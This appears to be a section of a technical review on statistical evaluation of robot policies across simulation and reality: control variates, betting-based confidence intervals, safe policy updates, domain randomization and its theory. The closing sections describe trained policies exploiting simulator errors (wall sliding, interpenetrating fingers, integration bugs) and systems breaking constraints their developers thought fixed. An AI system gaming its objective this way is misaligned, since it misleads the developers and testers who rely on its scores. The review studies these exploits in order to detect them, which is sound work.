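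The gains can be large when a simulator reproduces individual trials well. Luo and colleagues estimated the average distance to the nearest other vehicle in real driving at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real drives combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%.

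They then trained a small model to predict the legged robot's real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They conclude that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real trials. That estimate seems too high, because it treats 145 pairs as a replacement for 200 trials but leaves out the 50 pairs used to train the model. With those included, the method saves about five trials. The measured fall in variance, about 6%, is also equivalent to only about a dozen extra trials.

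Exact pairs are often impossible to get because nobody knows the position of every real object to the millimeter. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, avoid the need for them by training a network to predict success from the first camera image. In a block-stacking test, they trained it on 5,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, then applied it to 200 photographs of real block arrangements without running the robot. This consistently reduced the variance of the estimate. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving experiment in which a detailed simulator stood in for the real world.

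These methods can fail with small samples because they estimate the remaining variance from the same few pairs, and if that estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow. Badithela and colleagues checked this using two versions of a simulator, one of which stood in for reality. Their results suggest that control-variate intervals can miss the true mean more often as simulated trials are added. SureSim's intervals are more conservative and hold for any number of trials, which is partly why its savings are modest.

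### Looking at the results early

Ordinary confidence intervals also assume that the tester fixes the number of trials in advance. In practice, testers look at the results after, say, 20 trials, then stop if they like them or run 20 more if they don't. Each extra look is another chance to be misled by a lucky streak. An anytime-valid interval keeps its stated confidence however often the tester looks and whenever the tests stop.

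One way to build such an interval is to treat testing as a betting game. Suppose a gambler wants to disprove the claim that a policy succeeds half the time. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each physical trial, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the gambler reaches 20 units, the tester can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence. The tester plays the same game against every possible success rate, and the rates not yet rejected form the confidence interval.

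After each trial, the wealth changes by the rule

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (y − m))

where m is the claimed success rate, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the stake.

Simulation can help choose the stake. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) used a bank of simulators for this, but its method gave only a point estimate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extended the method to intervals. Each simulator predicts the mean and variance of the real scores, and the algorithm shifts weight toward the simulators whose predictions fit the real results so far.

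Suppose the claim is m = 0.5 and the simulators predict a success rate of 95%. At the full stake, the formula gives λ = 1.8, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and five in a row reject the claim. If the simulators predict 55%, λ is only 0.2 and rejection takes 32 successes in a row. But a confident prediction can be wrong, and with λ = 1.8 a failure cuts the wealth to a tenth of its value, so rejecting a false claim takes longer.

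A bad simulator widens the interval but never invalidates it, because no choice of stakes can make a fair game profitable on average. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives a short proof, which requires only that the tester choose each stake before seeing the outcome.

In experiments with artificial data and three robots, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. The difference was 32% with 30 or fewer trials and 10% with ten or fewer. Much of this improvement had little to do with robot simulation. For the tests on a wheeled manipulator and a four-legged robot, the "simulators" were made-up probability distributions with various means and variances. For a humanoid following joystick commands, Chen and Weng also tried three variants of a MuJoCo model, which did about as well overall as the made-up distributions and somewhat better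 in the first few trials. The results are good evidence for this way of betting, but they only weakly suggest that a detailed physics simulator adds much to it.

Similar methods can reduce the number of trials needed to tell which of two policies is better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does this by combining early stopping with scores that record more than success or failure.

### Testing a new policy on the old one's records

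All of these methods need physical trials of the policy being evaluated, which is a problem if the policy might be dangerous. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a test called Dejavu that a new policy can pass before it controls the real system. Developers train the new policy in simulation, but the test uses only records of an older policy, which must already be running safely.

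The test reweights those records. If the old policy chose a recorded action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, the step gets a weight of 1.2. The product of the weights along a recorded run is how many times as likely that run would be under the new policy. The weighted average of the recorded penalties, such as 1 for each entry into a hazard zone, then estimates the new policy's penalty in the real environment. Dejavu puts an anytime-valid upper bound on this average and deploys the new policy only if the bound is below a set limit.

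Each test has a small chance of letting an unsafe policy through, and over an endless series of updates these chances would add up. Dejavu therefore divides a fixed total risk among the tests. The basic shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. This keeps the probability that any policy in the series exceeds the limit below the chosen total.

The simulator doesn't appear anywhere in this guarantee. A poor one produces policies that fail the test, or that need more data to pass. But the guarantee rests on several other assumptions:

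- The first policy is safe, either by design or according to its own physical trials.
- Costs have a known maximum, and so does the product of the weights along a run.
- Nobody uses the old policy's records to train or select the new policy that those records will test.
- Recorded runs are independent, start from the same distribution of conditions, and come from a system whose dynamics don't change.

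The limit on the weights is the most restrictive. Ten steps with a weight of 1.2 each multiply to 6.2, so the new policy has to stay close to the old one. The method also requires the probability of each recorded action under both policies, so it can't directly evaluate a new policy against an old one that always responds to the same observation in the same way.

"Safe" here means that the average cost stays below a limit. The limit can cover rare harm, but testing it then takes a lot of data. Suppose a harmful run has a cost of 1, and the limit is one such run in 10,000. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound implies that a single test at 95% confidence needs at least about 60,000 recorded runs, even if none is harmful. That is twice what the 3/n rule requires, although the old policy can collect the records during its normal work.

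Nobody has yet shown the method working on a physical robot. The "production" environments in the experiments were also simulations: a running robot, a point robot that navigates around hazards, and a small grid of ice. Dejavu stayed within its safety guarantee in all three, even though the training simulators were deliberately optimistic. It also improved its policies more than the other methods that stayed safe. The budget in the first two environments was 10 million production steps, or about 139 hours for a robot that acts 20 times a second.

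### Failures that simulation misses

For rare harm, a simple argument limits how much any amount of simulation can add. Suppose the tester runs each scene both in simulation and on the robot. Whenever the robot fails, the simulated trial of the same scene either fails too or passes. The first case cannot be more common than simulated failures are overall, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of "real fails, simulation passes"

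Simulation can make the first term very small. If the policy passes 100,000 simulated trials without a failure, the term is at most about 0.003%. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, 2026) produce a guarantee of this kind for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor. They sample simulated scenarios until they can bound the probability of a violation, and start training again if they find one. The bound covers the distribution of simulated scenarios. They also ran the verified policies on real hardware, but those trials aren't part of the bound.

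Only paired trials can measure the second term. If a tester runs 50 pairs and the robot never fails where the simulation passed, the 3/n rule bounds the term at about 6%. The bound on the real failure rate is then also about 6%, whether the tester runs a thousand further simulations or a billion. Strictly, it is a little higher, because two statements that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with only 90%. Restoring 95% confidence in both together raises the bound on the second term to about 7%.

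If the robot passed all 50 trials, the tester could have obtained the 6% bound without a simulator. The simulator improves the bound only if the robot failed in some pairs and the simulation failed in the same ones. Reducing the second term below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pairs, which requires as many physical trials as before.

The term can also be large, as in the changed clutter scenes of *MANIGUARD*, where simulation missed every violation.

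A tester who applies the standard formulas carelessly can miss this limit. If all 50 pairs end in success, every difference is zero, and so is the estimated variance of the differences. An interval based on the normal approximation then treats the correction as known exactly, so its width reflects only the sampling error in the simulations. With enough simulations, 50 physical trials would seem to prove a failure rate of nearly zero. Intervals that are valid for any sample size, such as SureSim's, avoid this error.

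The tester can also assume the size of the gap instead of measuring it. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) bounds the real failure rate by the simulated rate plus an assumed gap. The mathematics is sound, but to claim a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs a reason to believe that the gap is smaller than that, and 50 clean pairs don't provide one.

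Measurements of individual components might make it possible to estimate a system's failure rate without testing the complete system thousands of times. *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) compares a model of each subsystem with measurements of that subsystem, then calculates an upper bound on the failure rate of the whole system given the models' errors. In practice, the bounds were still larger than safety applications usually require, and the paper suggests using them as a check before expensive physical tests.

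Knowing where harm can occur may help more. Suppose someone's hand is in the gripper's path in one trial in 1,000, and the robot can cause harm only then. Thirty physical trials with a dummy hand in the path and no failures bound the failure rate in that situation at about 10%, and therefore the overall rate at about 1 in 10,000. Without that knowledge, the same bound would take about 30,000 trials with no failures. Thirty are enough only if the tester already knows how often hands get in the way and that nothing else is dangerous, because the trials don't check either.

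Random sampling is also slow at finding other dangers. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes methods for estimating averages, including control variates, as inefficient for discovering rare failures. Deliberate search finds them faster, but the share of failures among the scenes it selects is not the robot's failure rate in use.

### When the assumptions fail

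Every formula in this section except Dejavu's reweighting assumes that the trials are independent, that the policy stays fixed, and that the test conditions match those of deployment. All three are hard to achieve on a real robot.

Trials run on the same afternoon share a camera calibration, a lighting level and a warm set of motors, so their outcomes can be correlated. To make trials closer to independent, Mahboob and colleagues restarted a small robot arm and let it cool for at least a minute before every attempt, which few testers would do thousands of times. If a tester runs 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of just 0.05, the trials give only about as much information about the failure rate as 500 independent ones. Adding sessions would improve the estimate more than lengthening existing ones.

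Developers also often retrain the policy every few weeks, and in principle each new version starts again at zero trials. Luo and colleagues use results from earlier versions to train their predictor, but not in the estimate itself, which requires fresh trials of the current version. Picking the version with the best score also biases the estimate upward. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 50 trials. The best of them will score about 90% by luck. A developer who reports that score overstates the version's success rate by about ten points. An anytime-valid interval doesn't correct for this, so the chosen version needs new trials.

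Test conditions are probably the hardest to get right. Luo and colleagues note that engineers tend to collect data in interesting or safety-critical situations, so the sample differs from ordinary use. The choice of scenes also affected SureSim's estimates. Its 120 real objects were meant to represent the objects the policy would meet, but the additional simulations used RoboCASA objects. In simulation, π0 scored 0.82 on copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the RoboCASA ones. Prediction-powered inference treats such a difference as chance in the selection of pairs and lowers the estimate of the real score from 0.825 to about 0.78. But the difference is an average over 100 random draws, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The RoboCASA objects were probably harder, and 0.78 is the better estimate only if the robot will work with objects like those.

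## Experiments with randomized simulators

Engineers rarely know the exact friction, mass or delay of the system they are simulating. Domain randomization varies these settings at random, so a policy cannot depend on one value. If the variation is wide enough, the real robot may behave like one more variant.

The engineer first chooses which settings e to vary and how widely, which defines a probability distribution p(e). At the start of each trial, the software draws a value for every setting. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest average score over these draws:

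maximize the average of J_sim(π; e), with e drawn from p(e)

Here J_sim(π; e) is the policy's expected score in a simulator with settings e. To test a finished policy, the engineer draws settings the same way and counts the successes. The ranges below come from two early experiments. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) reports the one on vision, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) reports the one on physics.

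| Setting | Range | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default | Peng |
| Friction of the pushed object | 0.1 to 5 | Peng |
| Time between actions | 40 ms plus a random delay averaging 1 to 8 ms | Peng |
| Motor controller gains | 0.5 to 2 times the default | Peng |
| Lighting | random number, position and direction of lights | Tobin |
| Camera pose | anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box, turned by up to 6° | Tobin |

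A policy without memory has to act in a way that works for every setting it might face. Suppose a two-finger gripper has to lift a 1 kg box. Each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where μ is the friction coefficient. That force is about 5 newtons for μ = 1.0 and 12 newtons for μ = 0.4, so a policy that can't tell the boxes apart has to use 12. If the engineer extends the friction range down to 0.1, the policy has to use 49 newtons, which may crush a light carton and would squeeze a trapped finger harder. In other tasks, a wide range tends to make the robot slow and cautious. According to Liu's notes on the Stanford lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, training can also fail altogether if the range is so broad that its settings require incompatible behavior.

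A policy with memory can partly avoid this drawback by inferring the current setting from the results of its recent actions. For example, it could grip the box lightly, then tighten its grip if the box slips.

### From random textures to a Rubik's cube

Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate simple geometric objects on a table from a single camera image. All the training images were simulated, with random colors, gradients and checkerboards on every surface, and looked nothing like a laboratory. The network was typically off by about 1.5 cm on real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. Accuracy fell sharply when training used fewer than 1,000 textures, and leaving distracting objects out of the training scenes raised the error in cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. A robot arm that used the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40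 trials. But conventional planning software moved the arm, so the experiment didn't test whether a policy would work despite errors in the simulated physics.

Peng and colleagues trained policies in simulation to push a puck across a table to a target. They varied 95 physical settings during training and made little effort to match the simulated arm to the real one.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the robot | Real trials |
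|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly helped. The benefit of memory is less certain, because the difference between 89% and 67% is only about one and a half standard errors. The team also retrained the recurrent policy with some settings held fixed. Success on the robot fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with fixed timing and 25% without sensor noise. Delay and noise therefore seem to matter at least as much as friction, although 12 to 27 trials per policy are too few to rank them.

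Researchers also call this approach ensemble training because the policy trains on many models. Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, used it to measure how well randomization makes up for a known error. Three small robots pushed a 0.34 kg cylinder along a set path. A policy trained with the correct mass strayed from the path by 2.33 cm on average, and one trained with a mass of 0.4 kg by 3.4 cm. When the mass varied around 0.4 kg during training, with a standard deviation of 0.03 kg, the error fell to 2.52 cm. Randomization removed most of the effect of the wrong mass, but training with the correct mass still gave a slightly smaller error.

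Choosing parameter ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated the process for OpenAI's cube-solving robot hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their algorithm starts with a single simulator fitted to the real hand, then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy. If the average score is above an upper threshold, the algorithm moves that edge outward by a fixed step. If the score is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Policies learned much faster with this gradual widening than with wide ranges from the start.

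The team first compared policies on an easier task, turning a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or time ran out.

| Ranges used in training | Mean successes in simulation (500 trials) | Mean successes on the robot (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
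| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Solving the cube was much harder. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry out a sequence of 43 rotations and flips. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. In these trials, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, it completed half of the sequence in two trials and all of it in none.

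There is good evidence that this policy used its memory to infer the physics. In 10,000 simulated trials, the average time to flip the cube fell from about 5.6 seconds on the first flip to 4 seconds later on, and rose again when the researchers erased the memory partway through. The researchers could also predict from the network's internal state whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. These predictions were close to chance at first, but over 80% correct after a few seconds of handling. The policy was also most likely to fail during the first few flips, which suggests that first contact may be the riskiest time for a policy that has to learn about an object by handling it.

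### Recent results and tests across physics engines

Randomization is now routine in simulation training, but success on hardware still varies widely. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to pick up mugs by the handle, randomizing the mugs' shapes and positions and the error in their estimated pose. The policy succeeded in 93% to 94% of simulated trials and in 16 of 20 real ones. The 95% confidence interval for the real success rate is about 56% to 94%, so the true rate could be almost as high as the simulated one or much lower.

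In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025), Lin, Sachdev and colleagues trained a humanoid with two multi-fingered hands. The real robot lifted large boxes in 80% of trials, grasped and moved smaller objects in 62.3%, and passed a block from one hand to the other in 52.5%. They suspect that their "naive domain randomization" partly explains the low handover rate, because the handover is the most dynamic of the three tasks. They didn't test this, and the handover was also the hardest task to learn in simulation.

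Another of their experiments shows that randomization may not make up for a badly fitted model. They compared policies trained with three versions of the robot model under otherwise identical conditions. The robot grasped the object in 8 of 10 attempts with the policy trained on the version that best reproduced the real robot's movements, in 3 with the policy from a middling version, and in none with the policy from the worst. Measured data can thus help center the randomization range, and can also justify narrowing it.

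Varying the settings of one physics engine doesn't change its equations or how it solves for contact forces, so some teams train in several engines at once. *PolySim* (2025) trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid to imitate a recorded human movement, then tested them in engines not used in their training. Policies trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim or both succeeded in 10% of trials in MuJoCo. Training in a third simulator, Genesis, as well raised this to 100%. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim use the same physics engine, which may be why combining those two didn't help.

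The 10% result suggests that randomization within a single engine may not be enough. MuJoCo is another approximation of the same rigid-body physics, and if randomizing masses and frictions doesn't prepare a policy for MuJoCo, it may not prepare the policy for a real floor. *PolySim* doesn't show whether success in a second engine predicts success on hardware, because all the policies it deployed on a physical G1 worked, leaving no hardware failures to compare.

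Using the second engine only as a test takes less work. *H2-COMPACT* (2025) trained a humanoid in Isaac Gym, with randomization, to carry loads together with a person, then checked the result in MuJoCo before trials on the robot. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) also used the second engine for training. It first trained behaviors in Isaac Lab, then trained a new policy to imitate them in a MuJoCo model that had been validated against the hardware, and deployed only the new policy.

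A policy that fails in the second engine depends on some detail that differs between the two engines. A pass is weaker evidence, because engines share many simplifications. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually treat a robot's links as perfectly rigid, although real links bend and vibrate under load, and rarely model wear. If both engines leave out an effect, their results can agree and still be wrong.

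### What a pass over a range proves

OpenAI's block experiment shows that a policy can score well in simulation and poorly on the robot. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulators drawn from those ranges, but 2.7 on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues explain that they had changed the hardware since tuning the ranges and hadn't retuned them. In the simulated test, this policy also scored slightly higher than one trained for the same time with automatic ranges, which did about five times as well on the robot.

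Passing simulated tests across a range of settings supports a claim about the physical robot only if the robot behaves like some setting in that range. Even then, the average success rate can mislead, because the real robot has one set of properties at any given time rather than a new random set for each trial. A policy that succeeds in 95% of simulated trials might fail 5% of the time in every setting, or fail every time in 5% of the settings. If the real robot matches one of those settings, it will always fail. This may be what happened to Peng's policy without randomized training, which succeeded in about half of the randomized simulations and in none of the ten real trials. Thousands of simulated trials without a failure don't remove the problem, because the rare failures that remain could all occur near the real robot's settings. Testers can partly guard against this by reporting results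 for each part of the range, especially its edges, instead of one average.

Varying a simulator's parameters over a range can't account for a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Suppose an engineer simulates a joint whose friction torque is b times its speed, and varies b between 0.4 and 1.0 N·m·s per radian. The controller applies a torque of 20 N·m per radian of error. Ignoring inertia and gravity, the error shrinks toward zero with a time constant of b/20, or 0.02 to 0.05 seconds, so the joint reaches its target in every simulated trial.

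The real joint also sticks, and doesn't start moving until the torque exceeds 0.5 N·m. It can therefore stop anywhere within 0.5/20 = 0.025 radians of the target, which puts the end of a half-meter forearm up to 12.5 mm from where it should be. Widening the range of b doesn't reveal this error, because even with b = 10 the simulated joint still reaches the target, though much more slowly. The engineer has to add sticking to the simulator and can then randomize its strength. Akkaya and colleagues did this for play in the motors and delayed actions, which their engine didn't model.

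Developers also try to account for unknown mechanisms by adding random disturbances. Lin and colleagues, for example, applied random forces to the simulated objects. This may make a policy more robust in general, but a random push can help or hinder a movement, whereas sticking always opposes it.

Not every missing mechanism matters, though. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid in ways the simulator didn't model. The policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials. Perhaps the puck moved much like one with lower friction, which was within the randomized range. A tester can find out whether a missing mechanism matters only by running the robot.

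### What theory guarantees

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that randomization can work without real training data under strict assumptions. The real system must exactly match one of the simulator's settings, and training must find the policy with the highest average score among all policies, including those that use memory. They bound how far this policy's score on the real system can fall below that of the best policy for that system. The bound doesn't cover the difference between simulated and real scores, so testers can't use it to decide how far to trust a simulated success rate.

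The core of the proof is short. Suppose the simulator has M settings, and some policy loses at most C points in each of them, for example by experimenting until it recognizes the setting. Its total loss over all settings is at most M × C. The policy with the best average can't have a larger total loss, but in the worst case all of that loss falls on the real setting. Its loss in reality is therefore at most M × C. Chen and colleagues construct a suitable policy for trials of H steps, which gives a bound of order

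D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as trials get longer. A policy without memory can't achieve this in the worst case, because it never works out which setting it is in.

The bound is far too loose to use as a safety figure. With ten settings, D = 20 and the unstated constant factor taken as 1, the bound exceeds H, the most a policy can lose, unless a trial lasts at least about 7 million steps. Peng's arm takes 25 actions per second, so a trial that long would take about 80 hours, whereas Peng's training trials lasted about four seconds.

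For continuous ranges, the bound also requires the policy's score to change smoothly around the real setting, and it is inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. That probability becomes tiny when many settings vary. For example, it is one in ten billion if "close" means landing in the right tenth of the range for each of ten settings.

For safety, the most important assumption is that D is finite, which means that the robot can always return to any earlier state. This is reasonable when the robot is only moving its arm, but not when it could break a glass or injure someone. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the length of the trial, which is the worst possible rate. A policy that learns how slippery an object is by letting it slip can recover if the object lands on the table, but it can't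 undo an injury if the object lands on someone's foot.

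## Policies that succeed by exploiting simulator errors

Training tries a huge number of behaviors in the simulator and keeps the ones that score highest. Because the simulator's errors inflate the scores of some behaviors, the finished policy is more likely to depend on those errors than a behavior picked at random would be.

Choosing the policy that scores best in simulation can exploit simulator errors even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 1,000 candidate gaits would each carry a real robot 1 m, and the simulator's error for each gait is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The best-scoring gait will appear to cover about 1.32 m. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this kind of overestimate the simulation optimization bias and shows that it is never negative. Running the winning gait in the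 simulator again doesn't correct the overestimate, because the error is the same every time.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes some early examples from evolved virtual creatures, collected from the researchers involved. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks to swim and jump. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's numerical integration accumulated and propelled them. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

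A mass on a spring shows why fast twitching pays. The basic Euler method computes each new position from the old velocity. If the mass oscillates at ω radians per second, every step of length h multiplies its energy by

1 + (hω)²

At 60 steps per second, each step increases the energy of a 1 Hz oscillation by about 1% and more than doubles the energy of a 10 Hz oscillation.

Modern training methods have the same problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 more cases of surprising behavior from across machine learning, including systems that broke constraints their developers thought were fixed. Similarly, if a world model predicts success for grasps that would fail in reality, a policy trained in it could learn to exploit that error.

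### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (*Sim2Real Predictivity*, 2020) measured how badly one such error can distort a test. They trained nine navigation models in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes, and ran them on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room with cardboard obstacles. They also scanned the room to make a simulated copy. Each model made the same 45 runs in both rooms. The runs took 40.5 hours on the robot and would take under a minute in simulation.

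With the settings of a public competition held in 2019, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. The correlation r between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. (Kadian and colleagues call r the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient when they use it to judge a simulator.)

One cause was that Habitat moved the simulated robot along a wall when it drove into one, whereas the real robot has bump sensors that make it stop. The training score made this worse because it rewarded short paths and measured each step as a straight line from start to end. A robot that slid around a corner got credit for a shortcut through the wall, and some paths were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

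Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of motor noise. Turning off both sliding and noise gave the best match and raised r to 0.844. For the score that includes path length, r rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, since the team picked the settings that worked best for these nine models in this room. Real motors are never perfectly accurate, so the better match with zero noise suggests that the noise model was wrong.

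It is clearer that sliding made the simulator a worse test than that it made the policies worse. Three of the nine models had trained with sliding on. On the robot, their average path-length score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although the two groups also differed in motor noise. The three did depend on sliding in simulated homes full of furniture, where their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.34 when Kadian and colleagues turned it off. The average for the other six fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

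Habitat still allows sliding by default, and some researchers have continued to train with it. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, examined a task in which the robot has to find the place shown in a photograph. FGPrompt, a published method that trains a small network from scratch, had seemed almost as good as DEBiT, a larger system whose vision module first learns to compare the positions of two cameras. But the FGPrompt code left sliding on, and the DEBiT code turned it off. Monaci and colleagues trained both types of agent under both settings and measured their success rates in simulation:

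| Training and test | Small network from scratch | Pre-trained DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then without, tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

The small network relied on sliding less than its drop from 83.6% to 31.7% suggests. When Monaci and colleagues turned sliding off for the network trained with it, the network lost 29 points. The rest of the drop is probably because the task is hard to learn without sliding, since the robot keeps getting stuck and rarely sees the goal.

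DEBiT lost 31 points in the same test, so pre-training didn't stop it from relying on sliding. But pre-training did let DEBiT learn the task without sliding. The small network did best when trained first with the unrealistic sliding setting and then without it. An error that would ruin a test can therefore be useful in training, as long as the final test excludes it.

### Collisions inside successful trials

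Sliding can also hide collisions in trials that count as successes. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six published agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They counted a contact whenever the simulator shortened a forward step because the full step would have left the navigable area. With sliding on, the share of successful trials on the main benchmark that included at least one contact ranged from 38.5% to 56.8% across the agents. OmniNav had the highest success rate (67.5%) and the highest share of successes with contact.

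When Pham and colleagues made obstacles block the agents instead of letting them slide, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav's fell to 31.4%. Between 44% and 91% of the successes that involved contact became failures, compared with 11% to 42% of those that didn't. Yet only three of the papers they surveyed that report standard results for this task state whether sliding was on.

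Much of the drop in success came from agents repeatedly pushing against the same obstacle. Pham and colleagues added a guard that records where a forward step failed, checks the depth camera for obstacles and turns the agent away. The guard raised the success rates of five agents by 6.9 to 29.3 points in the blocking simulator, without retraining.

The study doesn't show whether the agents learned to depend on sliding or it merely let them succeed despite their mistakes. Either way, a trial with several collisions looks like a clean success in a safety test. Pham and colleagues didn't measure force, so a contact could be a light brush or a hard impact. They also haven't tried the agents or the guard on a physical robot.

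### Fingers inside objects and motors without lag

Policies for robot hands can exploit the overlap that soft contacts allow between a simulated finger and an object. Abuelsamen (2026) explains in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that the depth of this overlap under a steady load is the load multiplied by a chosen compliance. With a compliance of 0.1 mm per newton, a finger that presses with 20 newtons sinks 2 mm into the object. A policy may then hold the object more securely than a real hand could.

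*IndustReal* (2023) counters overlap between simulated parts when training policies for assembly tasks. After each simulated attempt, the software calculates how deeply the parts overlapped. It excludes attempts with more than 1 mm of overlap from the policy update and uses the depth to weight the reward for the rest. On a peg-and-hole task, this reduced overlap the most of the three methods compared and gave the best learning overall.

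Researchers who work on robot hands rarely penalize a policy for letting simulated fingers overlap with the object. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods, and none of the 21 for turning an object in the hand includes such a penalty in the policy's reward. Some methods for imitating human motion limit overlap in the recorded movement that the policy copies, but don't check for it again in what the policy actually does. It is therefore unclear how many simulated successes depend on fingers being partly inside the object.

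Idealized motors can also make a policy look better than it is, because they favor violent movements that real motors can't follow. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to make an arm throw a ball as far as possible from a small bucket at its end. The arm's joints use harmonic drives, compact gears whose friction and lag are hard to model. The policy trained in the default simulator failed to throw the ball on the real arm. Randomizing the motors' control gains, friction and inertia didn't solve the problem, and the resulting policy was also unstable.

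The team addressed this with a learned motor model. Engineers usually train such models on measured torques, but this arm has no torque sensors. Fey and colleagues instead recorded how the joints moved under known commands, for about six minutes per joint. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrects the simulated torque at every time step, based on the joint's position and velocity errors over the last 100 milliseconds. The network's reward increased as the simulated joint followed the recorded movement more closely.

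This approach produced the longest real throws of the six compared and the smallest difference between simulated and real distance. Two other motor models produced promising throws in simulation, but these transferred less well to the real robot. With the arm mounted on a four-legged robot, the whole machine threw a ball about 20 m, slightly farther than in simulation.

Even with the better motor model, the simulation didn't include damage to the arm's links, so training couldn't penalize movements for causing it. During development, the athletic movements broke two links and slightly bent a third, and the team had to reinforce the arm.

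### How to detect exploits

Fixing one exploit often exposes another. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms in which the algorithm put every atom at the same point. The physicists involved corrected their model, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration. Testers therefore also need methods that can catch exploits nobody has thought of.

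One option is to check every simulated trial against basic physics. Software can flag deep overlaps, and it can check that

energy at the end − energy at the start ≤ work done by the motors and other outside forces

If a trial breaks this rule, the simulator has created energy, as it did for Sims's swimmers. But a robot that slides along a wall neither overlaps it nor gains energy, so both checks would miss the Habitat exploit. They would also miss an idealized motor, because the energy check doesn't test whether a real motor could do the same work. Detecting an idealized motor requires comparing its torque, speed and delay with those of the real one.

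Some navigation software registers a collision only when the robot fails to move, so it can miss contact when the robot slides. Pham and colleagues found that this check missed 77.7% to 87.6% of the trials with contact. For one agent, the check detected contact in 6.4% of successful trials, while the true figure was 41.7%.

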